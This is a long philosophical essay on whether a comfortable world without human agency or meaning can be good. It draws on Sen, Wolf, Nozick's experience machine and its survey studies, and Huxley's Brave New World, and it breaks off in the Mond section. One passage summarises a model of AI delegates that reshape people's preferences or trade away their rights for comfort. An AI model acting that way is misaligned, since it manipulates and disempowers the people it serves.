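# Whether a comfortable world without human agency or meaning can be good

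## Welfare, agency and meaning, and how they can come apart

A world might keep people healthy, safe and content while they lose control over their own lives, their shared future and the projects that gave their lives a point. Philosophers have long asked whether such a world could be good, as have novelists, economists and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "welfare". Narrow welfare means pleasure, health, material comfort and satisfaction with one's life. Broad welfare means everything that makes a life go well for the person who lives it. People dispute whether that includes agency, which is the ability to form aims, choose among real options and bring about results by acting. Meaning is distinct from both kinds of welfare and refers to the worth or purpose a life has through what a person devotes it to.

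### Two equally pleasant lives

Suppose Nora decided some years ago to start a choir in her town. She found the hall, chose the music and recruited a new accompanist after losing two, and she now spends most of her evenings on the choir. Paul also sings in a choir, but attentive helpers found it for him. They also found his flat, his friends and his food, and they have always judged correctly what he would enjoy. Nora and Paul enjoy their days equally, and each gets everything they want. Paul has no wish to have done more of it himself. Is Nora's life going any better than his?

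Derek Parfit, in 1984, sorted theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories, a division that *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* also follows. For a hedonist, what is good for someone is pleasure and the absence of pain. Nora and Paul are then equally well off, because the example makes their pleasures equal. A hedonist can fairly add that real pairs like this are rare, since running things is often enjoyable and having them done for you is often dull. But that is a point about how often the case comes up. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience its user likes, tests the same theory more severely.)

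On a desire theory, a thing is good for a person only if the person desires it. Nora and Paul again seem equally well off, since Nora wanted a choir that she had built and has one, and Paul wanted to sing and does. But if Paul's helpers brought him up to want only what they could supply, his desires are adaptive preferences, shaped by limited options or by conditioning, and satisfying them may not show that he is well off. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) describes a disabled person who cannot move about freely but is contented, through resignation or by coming to terms with it. A measure of that person's happiness or satisfied desires would hardly show the deprivation. A desire theorist can appeal instead to what Paul would want if he were fully informed and nobody had conditioned him. That may show that he is worse off than Nora, but only if he would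 then want to run his own affairs. He might not, since some people still like being looked after when they know the alternatives.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person even if they bring no pleasure and the person doesn't want them. If the list contains only health, friendship and knowledge, Nora and Paul may still be equally well off; if it also includes achievement or autonomy, Nora is better off. Most people are probably looking for this second answer, but the theorist reaches it by putting agency on the list, and anyone who doubts that agency belongs there still needs to be given a reason.

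### Sen on agency and well-being

One response is to stop using welfare as the only measure. In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen (1985) assesses a person both by her well-being, meaning how well her life is going for her, and by her agency, meaning how far she can bring about the things she values, whatever they are. According to the abstract, these are two perspectives, "neither of which can subsume the other".

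His main reason is that people have aims that are not about themselves. In *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, a study of how to measure agency in surveys, Alkire (2008) highlights what Sen calls the "open conditionality" of agency, meaning that agency is not tied to any one type of aim. A person may care about her neighbours, a political cause or the survival of a language. We can know how well her life is going for her without knowing whether any of these aims is being met.

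Agency and well-being can therefore conflict. Alkire gives the example of a woman who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter. She does well as an agent because she is doing what she thinks is important, but her well-being suffers because she goes home tired and anxious. Alkire also quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that, once he had learned to read, the thought of freedom constantly tormented him with his wretched condition. Alkire uses the passage to explain why people who study poverty want to measure agency, but it also illustrates the conflict. Reading set Douglass on the way to freeing himself but made him less content, so someone judging only by his contentment would have counted learning to read as a harm.

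Sen also makes an argument about responsibility, which seems weaker. It uses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and so save the rest. Other people have a straightforward reason to be glad if Jim kills the one, but Jim has to consider that he would be the killer. Alkire doubts that this is about agency, and thinks it concerns how a person should assess an outcome he helped to cause. That seems right, and Sen's distinction does not need this argument.

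Sen thinks that an integrated person's well-being will probably, and perhaps inevitably, be affected by how she fares as an agent. He also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* sets out the four measures that result, which are well-being achievement, agency achievement, well-being freedom and agency freedom. Paul does very well on the first, but we cannot yet say how he does on the other three, because a refinement in Sen's account complicates Paul's case.

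Sen distinguishes control from effective power. A person has control when she makes the choices and operates the procedures herself, whether or not she succeeds. She has effective power when things turn out a certain way because she would have chosen it. Paul has no control, but he has effective power as long as his helpers take his wishes as their reason for acting, so on Sen's account he keeps part of his agency. He could lose that part without noticing if the helpers started producing his wishes, or if they began to act on their own idea of what is good for him and it happened to match what he wished.

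In the 1987 lecture, Sen notes that male life expectancy at birth in England and Wales rose by 6.5 years between 1941 and 1951, compared with 1.2 years in the previous decade. He attributes this largely to rationing, the public distribution of food and the new National Health Service. Although rationing took some control away from every household, Sen treats the longer lives as a sign of greater freedom, because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. So people do not lose their agency merely because others arrange a good deal for them.

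Sen also restricts agency to the pursuit of aims that survive some assessment, which Alkire sums up as goals that people value and have reason to value. The drawback, she notes, is that one cannot then use the concept to analyse cruelty, theft or oppression. On the plainer definition, the ability to form aims and bring about results, a torturer exercises agency too. Anyone who says that a world without agency has lost something of value should probably concede that it is better off without some of the agency it lost.

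### Wolf on meaning

Nora has something else that Paul may lack, and neither pleasure nor choice quite describes it. In her two lectures *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), the philosopher Susan Wolf begins by observing that people usually justify what they do by self-interest or duty, but that much of life fits neither. She visits her brother in hospital, spending a depressing hour in a cramped room, and stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She does these things out of love, and does not think they are best for her or that morality requires them. She thinks people act for the same kind of reason when they practise the cello, weed a garden or rewrite a philosophy paper well past the point where it does them any good.

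From these cases she argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care fairly deeply about something that is worth caring about. The person also has to engage with it actively, by creating, protecting, promoting or honouring it, because recognising its value from a distance is not enough.

The test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemn to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would turn a terrible existence into an excellent one. Wolf disagrees. Although the task no longer bores Sisyphus, it still achieves nothing. If his life feels as good to him as it can and still lacks something, what it lacks must be objective. She also suggests that the treatment may leave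 him worse off. She can imagine anyone finding stone-rolling fulfilling only if they see something in it that isn't there, or if the drug has so reduced their intelligence and imagination that they no longer notice how dull it is.

Wolf does not think value without caring is enough for meaning either. If Sisyphus's rolling stone frightened off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby community, but he neither knew nor cared, she does not think his life would be more meaningful. She says something similar about an assembly-line worker who knows that his work is useful but can take no pride in it. She therefore rejects the view that a meaningful life simply needs some fulfilment and, separately, some contribution to the world. She thinks the person has to find fulfilment in the thing that has the value.

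Meaning in this sense differs from happiness, since the activities that grip people (writing a book, training for a triathlon, caring for an ailing friend) also expose them to stress, pain and disappointment. It also differs from morality, since playing the cello can be meaningful even though nobody has a duty to do it. Wolf still thinks we have serious reason to want meaning for ourselves and for people we care about. It therefore fits most naturally within broad welfare but outside narrow welfare.

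The obvious difficulty is the word "worth". Wolf says that one cannot make sense of meaning without granting some objectivity to value judgements, and she admits that people are uncomfortable judging how others live. Her examples of worthless pursuits include smoking pot all day, endless crosswords and copying out *War and Peace* by hand. A reader who thinks that no pursuit is objectively better than another will keep only the part of her account about fulfilment. Wolf argues that this leaves a form of hedonism, on which the fulfilled Sisyphus lacks nothing. People who share Taylor's reaction to the case may be content with that, but anyone who finds it unacceptable has a reason to accept some objective standard, though the case does not establish which one.

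Meaning is also different from agency. Nora could have freely chosen to copy out *War and Peace* and carried the project through, but on Wolf's view it would have given her life no meaning. Paul's helpers might give him a frail parent to care for, and he might come to love doing it well. He would then have meaning in his life without having chosen its source, though on Wolf's view he could not have it while he stayed passive. A comfortable world could therefore leave meaning more or less intact if people still had worthwhile things to do, even if others chose those things for them. It could also leave people free to choose but without any worthwhile options.

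### Three claims about the value of agency

Most people who compare Nora with Paul feel that he is missing something, but one could make three quite different claims about what kind of loss this is.

The *constitutive claim* is that agency is part of broad welfare. On this view, Paul's life goes less well for him because acting on one's own aims is among the things that make a life go well. The *independent claim* is that agency has value apart from welfare, so Paul's situation is worse in some respect even if he is just as well off as Nora. The *instrumental claim* is that agency is valuable only because people who run their own affairs tend to end up healthier, richer or happier, so nothing is missing if those outcomes are the same without it.

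Standard economics comes close to the instrumental claim. Sen illustrates this with the consumer's budget set, which is all the bundles of goods she can afford. If every bundle except the one she would have picked is removed, she has no choice left, but standard theory treats her as exactly as well off as before. Sen shows that this attitude is found on both the left and the right. He describes Milton Friedman as defending free choice mainly because it is productive, and finds the same instrumental reasoning in the socialist pricing models of Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. By contrast, James Buchanan on the right and Karl Marx on the left valued freedom for itself.

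Some cases count against the instrumental claim because something seems wrong even though the outcome is the same. In Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities*, a woman called Natasha would choose to go out for the evening, but authoritarian bosses order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, and they have still violated her freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* makes a similar comparison between fasting and starving. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state, but the person who fasts has chosen not to eat. An instrumentalist can answer that we react to these cases because bosses who give such orders, and conditions in which people starve, usually lead to something worse. That is a reasonable suspicion about Natasha's case, but it is less convincing if we stipulate that she will never receive another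 order, because this one still seems objectionable.

These examples count against the instrumental claim, but they do not help us choose between the other two. They leave open whether Natasha's evening is worse *for her* or whether someone has wronged her without making her life go worse. Sen warns against treating such questions as one. How much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to her well-being and how much it matters to the social good are separate questions.

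The best-known objection to the constitutive claim comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. According to Pettit (2001), Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of the person, in which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what it contains. On that picture, being looked after by somebody else could not make a person's life go well. Cohen thought this overestimated the place of freedom and activity in well-being, and Pettit agrees that the criticism would be damaging if accurate. It does count against a strong version of the claim, in which nothing else is good without agency, but not against a weaker one. In the weaker version, a warm bed is good for Paul no matter who made it, and deciding some things himself would also be good for him.

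The independent claim has a different problem. When asked why autonomy matters, its defenders often reply that an autonomous life is a better life to lead, which just repeats the constitutive claim. The example of the shelter volunteer gives them a better reply. She wants homeless people to have somewhere to sleep. If someone took away her power to help with that but kept her rested and cheerful, she would object that she could no longer help them, not that her own life was going badly.

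The constitutive claim has a recent formal version. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, re-examines a central result of welfare economics, which states that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Perrier's concern is with economies that contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), where software may choose on people's behalf or influence what they want. His welfare function for a person *i* is

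W<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, s).

How well a person fares depends on three inputs. The first, x, is the goods she consumes, and it is the only input in standard theory. The second, r, is the set of rights that bear on her autonomy, such as what she may choose and under what protections. The third, s, is the institutional background she shares with everyone else, which consists of the rules on delegation, manipulation, liability and the checking of claims.

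Perrier gives two reasons for adding the rest. First, people value autonomy in itself, so welfare depends partly on it. Second, the benefit someone gets from a bundle of goods depends on how she came to choose it, since satisfying a preference that somebody induced in her is not equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself. An economist might object that people's preferences already include everything they value, including autonomy. Perrier accepts this where preferences are stable, informed and free from manipulation. But he replies that autonomy is also a condition under which preferences form, so one cannot use the resulting preferences to show that they were formed autonomously.

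Paul's helpers fit Perrier's model rather well. Perrier calls an AI system that chooses for someone a delegate, and he measures the gap between the delegate's objective U and the person's welfare W as D = U − W. Under some technical conditions, the welfare that the person loses through the delegate's choices is at most twice the largest absolute value of D. If helpers never misjudged Paul's tastes but aimed only at his comfort, and his welfare also depended on r, their objective would still differ from his welfare, and they might trade away his rights for small gains in comfort. In another of Perrier's examples, a firm sells a service at a low price while it reshapes its customers' attention and preferences, and the customers can be worse off even though the market clears.

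Perrier argues in the text that autonomy is part of welfare and then writes that claim into the function, so the model does not prove it. The definition requires only that W be continuous. It does not fix how much r should count against x, and even a function that ignored r would satisfy it. But the model does make the consequences of the constitutive claim easy to see.

Suppose that W rises with r, as the constitutive claim requires. If Paul's rights fall from r to r′ while his goods x and the public rules s stay the same, then W(x, r′, s) is less than W(x, r, s). He is worse off, although he consumes what he did before. The definition allows more goods, x′, to compensate him fully, so that W(x′, r′, s) = W(x, r, s), but this trades one part of his welfare for another. With everything else equal, eroding agency reduces broad welfare, because agency is part of broad welfare.

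The question "could people keep their welfare and lose their agency?" is therefore badly posed. Two people may agree about everything that happens in a world and still answer differently, because one accepts the constitutive claim and says no while the other accepts the independent claim and says yes. A better question is whether people could keep their narrow welfare, which excludes agency by definition. In principle, they clearly could stay healthy, comfortable and satisfied while their agency declined. We can then ask what they have lost, how bad that loss is, and how much hardship would be worth accepting to prevent it, without first settling which theory of welfare is true.

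### One person's agency and a people's

The discussion so far concerns individuals, but much of the worry about comfortable worlds concerns whole societies. Collective self-direction is the ability of people together to decide, and to change, where their society is going. Sen saw that it does not reduce to individual choice. A single resident cannot choose clean air for a city, for example. In a passage that Alkire quotes, Sen observes that there are many liberties people cannot exercise separately, and that we may have to understand effective power in terms of what all or nearly all members of a group would have chosen.

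In *A Common Good Approach to Development*, Garza-Vázquez (2022) criticises the literature for discussing agency mostly at the individual level, and existing indicators for putting too much weight on individuals' ability to make choices. He describes collective agency as a population's opportunity to identify, organise and act together to achieve common goals, and he includes the freedom to imagine things together as one of its dimensions.

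People can have personal agency without collective agency, or the reverse. A strict commune might settle everything by vote, including meals and working hours, so that its members jointly direct their way of life but each decides very little alone. The opposite case is more relevant to a comfortable world. Nora might live in a society where everyone may choose a career, a partner and a hobby, but where nothing the citizens do, alone or together, influences its laws, its economy or its long-run course. She could still run her choir, and in a survey she would report plenty of control over her own life. If we also judge her society by whether its members can change its direction, it does very badly, and no amount of personal choice makes up for that.

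### Two senses of "comfortable extinction"

People sometimes use the phrase "comfortable extinction" for the fear behind this question. The phrase has no standard definition and has at least two senses.

In the literal sense, humanity dies out without much suffering, perhaps because people stop having children, and the last generation lives pleasantly to the end. In the figurative sense, humans live on in comfort, possibly in great numbers and for a very long time, but no longer direct anything that matters.

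Literal and figurative extinction involve different losses. Literal extinction ends narrow welfare along with everything else, because nobody is left to have any. It need not involve an earlier loss of agency, since the last generation might have freely chosen to be the last. How bad it is depends largely on one's view of the value of future people who would otherwise have existed. In figurative extinction, the future people do exist, and they live in comfort. If, as some argue, their comfort could not outlast the power to defend it, their position would be bad for an ordinary instrumental reason. If it could, any objection has to rest on agency or meaning, and those who object have to explain why these matter for people who have everything else and do not miss them.

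## Nozick's experience machine

A hedonist would conclude that people who live in comfort but no longer direct anything have lost nothing if they feel no worse. Nozick proposed the best-known test of this conclusion in "The Experience Machine," a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience at all. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. While she is inside, she doesn't know about the tank and thinks everything is really happening. Everyone may plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others, and Nozick tells the reader to ignore who would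 service the machines. He then asks whether the reader would plug in for life.

Nozick thinks we would not plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for a long time is courageous, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine would limit us to a man-made reality. It could simulate contact with a deeper reality but not provide it.

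He then imagines other machines that would fix these faults. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. Nozick is sure that even if we could use it first, we would still refuse to plug into the experience machine. A result machine would produce in the real world any result that you would have produced yourself. He doesn't discuss it in detail, but says that what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps we want to live actively ourselves, in contact with reality.

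Nozick revised the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice is for the rest of one's life, the machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy, and a random device can supply some uncertainty. He sets aside whether we could know that we are not already in a machine, and whether the machine's world might count as real. He asks whether nothing matters except how a life feels, so that life in the machine would be the best possible life or tie for best. Whether it would be better than a life of torture is irrelevant to that question.

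Nozick adds an example that needs no technology. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but critics snicker behind his back, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, however pleasant it felt. Nozick says the man wants what he believes about his art and family to be true, and takes pleasure in it only because he thinks it is.

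By 1989 Nozick has also expanded his account of contact with reality. He thinks we want to explore the world, respond to it, change it and share it with other people, as well as hold true beliefs about it. A machine could give everyone coordinated parts of one illusion, which he finds less objectionable than a private illusion but still objectionable. He also notes that a person on the machine would apparently make no choices, and that we want our choosing to be real. He does not object to using the machine briefly.

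### From refusing to what matters

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they consider perhaps the best version of the argument against hedonism. In a shortened form it runs:

1. Judged only by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, even when they ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality.
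3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people for its own sake is that it is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good for people in itself except pleasure, as they feel it from the inside.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Premise 1 is part of the story, premise 5 is a definition, and a survey can check premise 2. The argument gets from "people would refuse" to "something besides experience matters" through premise 3, which concerns what people care about, and premise 4, which concerns whether they are right to care about it. Both are inferences to the best explanation, so anyone who finds a better explanation of the refusals can block the argument without denying that people refuse.

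A more direct argument would infer what is valuable from what most people value. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, objects that most people value wealth too, and it does not follow that someone who doesn't value it is making a mistake. Nozick did not argue this way. He thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He denied that the machine is inadequate because it fails to give us what we desire, so his position also differs from a desire theory of welfare. As Buscicchi notes, some people would like to plug in, and a desire theorist seems committed to saying that they would be better off inside.

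### What people choose

Premise 2 holds up well for Nozick's 1974 scenario. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented the scenario to 79 first-year students in philosophy and marketing classes. Of these, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but it is difficult to explain why.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse the experience machine mostly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. He tested this by reversing the choice. He asked people to imagine being told that their brain had been connected to an experience machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a computer program. He then asked whether they would like to leave.

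According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would return to reality if they learned they had been living in an experience machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to return. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, only 13% did. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did, so half preferred the machine to what was presumably the more luxurious life.

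The Monaco result is the most interesting, because neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains it very well. De Brigard's explanation, that people value the life they are used to even if it is virtual, fits better. But each version had only 24 students, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), so the 54% is 13 people. De Brigard also didn't test Nozick's original scenario on his own students, so we can only compare his figures with those from other groups. Buscicchi uses the 13% to show how far the preference for reality drops when the choice is reversed. That figure needs particular caution because it comes from the prison version, and Nozick had explicitly excluded comparisons with dire alternatives.

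Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also objects that De Brigard's students imagine they are already in the machine. This makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias would favour staying in it. De Brigard's design can therefore show that the bias exists, but not what people would think without it.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about somebody else. In his scenario a stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching regularly between them without knowing it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember making the choice. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on everyone else and assuming that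 the machines always work perfectly. This time 54.5% chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.)

Weijers also tested intermediate versions, which roughly show how much each change contributed. Removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's scenario, while still asking people about their own lives, raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. Only the last change isolates the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too, but it may also make people care less about anything except the stranger's comfort. Status quo bias therefore appears to be real, but it probably explains only part of the increase.

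In another experiment, which Buscicchi also describes, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. Only 29% of participants accepted the machine, but 53% accepted an "experience pill", which changes how good a person feels without changing her perception of the world. Some of the difference may arise because a pill is more familiar than a tank full of electrodes. But someone who takes the pill keeps her real friends, work and surroundings. If many people refuse the machine because it would cut them off from these things, as Nozick thought, we should expect them to mind the pill less.

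### Bias, distrust and duties to others

Hedonists have used these survey results to reply to Nozick. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes them as arguing that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. On this view, people refuse the machine for reasons that have little to do with the value of reality, and premise 3 is false. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends a reply of this kind and adds that people may also be averse to risk.

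Some people do seem to distrust the machine. In Weijers's test of the original scenario, 34% of the students who refused gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Weijers thought another 10% had overactive imaginations, since they called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi thinks this is unfair, because Nozick himself gives the machine's artificiality as a reason to refuse it. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of these two kinds, as did 39% of the laypeople who chose it.

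Answers that cite duties to others are harder to classify. Some participants said that they had responsibilities, or that a girlfriend would be sad, although Nozick had stipulated that nobody needs to stay behind to help. If they meant that leaving would be wrong, their answers are not evidence about what is good for the person who leaves. But they may have meant that they wanted to be with the actual people they loved, which is a desire for something besides experience.

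Weijers later tested how relationships affect the choice. He offered a permanent place in a machine to 140 Americans recruited online, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He then told another 101 people that their family and friends had all moved into their own machines and would be out of reach either way. The share accepting rose to 68%. Weijers infers that reality is only about half as valuable to people without their existing relationships. A hedonist can explain the increase by saying that reality had become lonelier while the machine still offered convincing company. This doesn't explain the first survey, in which most participants preferred the real people in their lives to the improved versions the machine offered.

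The debunking reply therefore weakens Nozick's argument without giving hedonists much support. Although Boris will be far happier in the machine and participants had instructions to think only of him, about 45% still chose reality. Weijers thinks his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

Rowland adds that even the people who chose the machine need not be hedonists. They may think that reality and pleasure are both good for Boris, but that so much pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. De Brigard's results fit this, since many more students said they would stay in the machine when their real life would be in prison than when it would be in Monaco.

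### Lin's comparison of two lives

Asking people whether they would enter the machine may have been a mistake. *How to Use the Experience Machine* (Lin, 2015) instead compares two people, A and B, whose whole lives feel exactly the same from the inside. A lives in the real world and B lives in a machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin argues that A has higher welfare. Hedonism implies that their welfare is equal, because their lives contain the same pleasures and pains, so if Lin is right, hedonism is false.

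Neither A nor B ever changes from one kind of life to the other, so there is no status quo to protect. We don't have to imagine climbing into a tank, or predict what we would do if someone offered us one. The argument relies on a direct judgement about how well the two lives go, not on claims about what people desire or value, so it doesn't need premises 2 and 3. Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

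Rowland tested a similar comparison on 81 people recruited online, using a version of the Boris story in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

One obvious fault is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Buscicchi thinks this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the boxes. This seems a fairly good reply, though including the third option would have been better.

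Weijers and Nicholls make a more serious objection, which they call the "freebie" problem. Suppose you think there is a probability *p* that contact with reality adds value *v* to a life. If the two lives feel the same, the real one has an expected advantage of *p* × *v*, which is above zero unless you are certain that reality adds nothing. So someone who was 99% sure of hedonism should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses no pleasure by it. Nozick's original case doesn't have this problem, since anyone who chooses reality there must give up a great deal of pleasure.

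The objection works well against Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose, but less well against Lin, who asks which life is better. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should answer that A's life is probably no better than B's, even if he would pick A's to be safe. Weijers and Nicholls doubt that our intuitions separate the two questions neatly, and they may be right. They suggest asking people to rate, from 1 to 10, a very happy life in a machine and a slightly happy life in reality, both very different from their own. This would allow ties and make people weigh happiness against reality.

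Two further objections concern the source of our judgement about A and B. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it contributes something to the world. Comparing lives that do no good to anyone else might avoid this objection, but it would then be harder to say what A had achieved. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality, so our intuitions against hedonism are not good evidence. Lin answers that even if pleasure explains how we came to value things, it doesn't follow that pleasure is the only thing worth valuing. Evolution may have shaped our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but few people conclude that reproduction is the only good.

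### Contact with reality and real action

If Lin is right that something besides experience is good for people, we still don't know what it is, because the machine takes away two things at once. The person in the tank loses contact with reality, since nearly everything she believes about her life is false. She also stops doing anything, since she isn't writing the novel or making the friend. Someone who refuses to plug in might object to only one of these losses, and her refusal wouldn't show which. Lin's comparison has the same limitation, because A has both things and B has neither.

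Paul's helpers arrange his life for him, but he has lost only one of the things a person loses in the experience machine. He sings in a real choir with real friends, and he may know that his helpers found them for him. Someone who refuses the machine only because it deceives people has no reason to object to Paul's life, but someone who refuses because she wants to do things herself may object strongly.

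Nozick's result machine is closer to Paul's situation. The machine produces real results, and the user need not be mistaken about them, but she doesn't bring them about herself. In Sen's terms, she keeps her effective power but loses control. Nozick evidently found this disturbing, but he gave little argument for it, and none of the surveys tested it.

Weijers's notes describe an earlier run of the Boris experiment, in 2011, in which students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions. In the later version, students read that people in the machine only felt as if they did. With the first wording, 60% of students (75 of 124) chose the machine, and 54.5% did with the second. A drop is what one would expect if real choices mattered to people, but this one is small enough to be chance, and the two groups came from different years.

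A survey by Inglis (2021), which Buscicchi also reports, asked about a whole world instead of a single life. Participants at a Chinese university imagined that every sentient being was in a machine that produced constant, heroin-like pleasure, without even the illusion of a life. Only 5.3% thought this would be a good future that we should want to achieve. But that world also lacks friendship, knowledge and all variety of experience, so we can't attribute the low figure to the loss of agency.

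In a comfortable real world, people could still know one another and understand their situation, including that they were no longer in charge. The experience machine does not settle whether they would be missing anything important.

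## Huxley's Brave New World and the value of struggle

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) describes a comfortable society in which people's experiences are real rather than simulated. They have jobs, lovers and games of Obstacle Golf, and most of them are happy. Ten World Controllers govern them and ensure that they want only what the state supplies. Most readers find the society repellent but disagree about why. Only some of their reasons would apply equally to a society that people had chosen for themselves.

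### How the World State keeps people content

The World State grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who do the intellectual work, to Epsilons, who operate lifts and clean sewers. Each Alpha or Beta egg produces one person, but technicians split each lower-caste egg into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. They also deliberately give these embryos less oxygen the lower their caste, which stunts first the brain and then the skeleton.

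Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and give them electric shocks. After two hundred lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state wants this because books might undo their conditioning and a love of flowers creates no demand for factory goods. Older children hear recorded slogans in their sleep. One lesson, which teaches Betas to be glad they are Betas, plays 120 times a session, three times a week, for thirty months. The director of the London hatchery explains that all conditioning aims to make people like a social destiny they cannot escape.

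Adults rarely have to wait for anything. Nobody has parents or a spouse, and everyone is expected to sleep with everyone else. When Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, asks some students whether they have ever had to wait long for something they wanted, one recalls waiting nearly four weeks for a girl. People can treat any remaining distress with soma, a drug that gives them a holiday from reality without a hangover.

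The Controllers have also suppressed whatever might unsettle people. They have banned all books from before the year 150 of their calendar, which starts with Henry Ford's first Model T. Mond keeps the Bible in a safe. They have replaced tragedy with "feelies", films whose audiences can feel the kissing, and they let scientists work only on immediate practical problems. Earlier rulers machine-gunned eight hundred people who wanted a simpler life and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum, but their successors found that conditioning worked better than force.

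The conditioning doesn't work on everybody. Bernard Marx, an Alpha psychologist, is lonely and resentful, and the hatchery director still dreams about a girl he lost on holiday more than twenty years ago. But Lenina Crowne is more typical. When Bernard asks her on a date whether she wishes she were free, she answers that she is free to have the most wonderful time.

### Mond and the Savage

John, known as the Savage, is the main critic of this society. He grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, where his mother Linda, a World State citizen, was stranded. He learned much of what he knows from Shakespeare. After coming to London, he tries to liberate a crowd of Deltas by throwing their soma out of a hospital window. They attack him, the police calm everyone with soma vapour, and Mond calls him in for a talk.

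Mond's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are well off if they are healthy and safe, get what they want and never want what they can't get.
2. Strong attachments, great art, religion and free science make people discontented or make society unstable.
3. Unstable societies end in misery, as the Nine Years' War showed.
4. So a society has to choose between lasting happiness and these other things.
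5. Happiness matters more.

Mond admits that happiness requires sacrifice, saying that it "has got to be paid for." He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies. He was once a good physicist, and he gave up science to look after other people's happiness.

Mustapha Mond has a good deal to offer. His citizens have no wars, whereas in the Nine Years' War, nearly five centuries earlier, aeroplanes dropped anthrax bombs on Berlin and Paris. They are never ill, and anyone who has lost a child to typhoid would have reason to take that seriously. They keep their youthful vigour into old age and do not fear death. They are also never alone, which should matter to the Savage, who suffered when the people of the reservation shut him out. Even dissidents do fairly well, because the Controllers send them to islands full of other independent-minded people.

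The fourth step is the weakest. Mond supports it with two experiments. In the first, the Controllers gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas to run. Those assigned low-grade work schemed constantly to get out of it, and within six years a civil war had broken out. After 19,000 had been killed, the survivors asked the Controllers to govern them again. In the second, a four-hour working day in Ireland led only to unrest and greater use of soma. But the Cypriot Alphas had been conditioned only for high-grade work, so their failure is weak evidence about people without that conditioning. The Irish had learned from infancy to hate solitude, and the lower castes among them to hate books, so it is not surprising that they had no use for free time. Mond also admits that his government holds back thousands of labour-saving inventions to keep the lower castes occupied, so he can't defend breeding Epsilons on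 the ground that somebody has to do the dull work.

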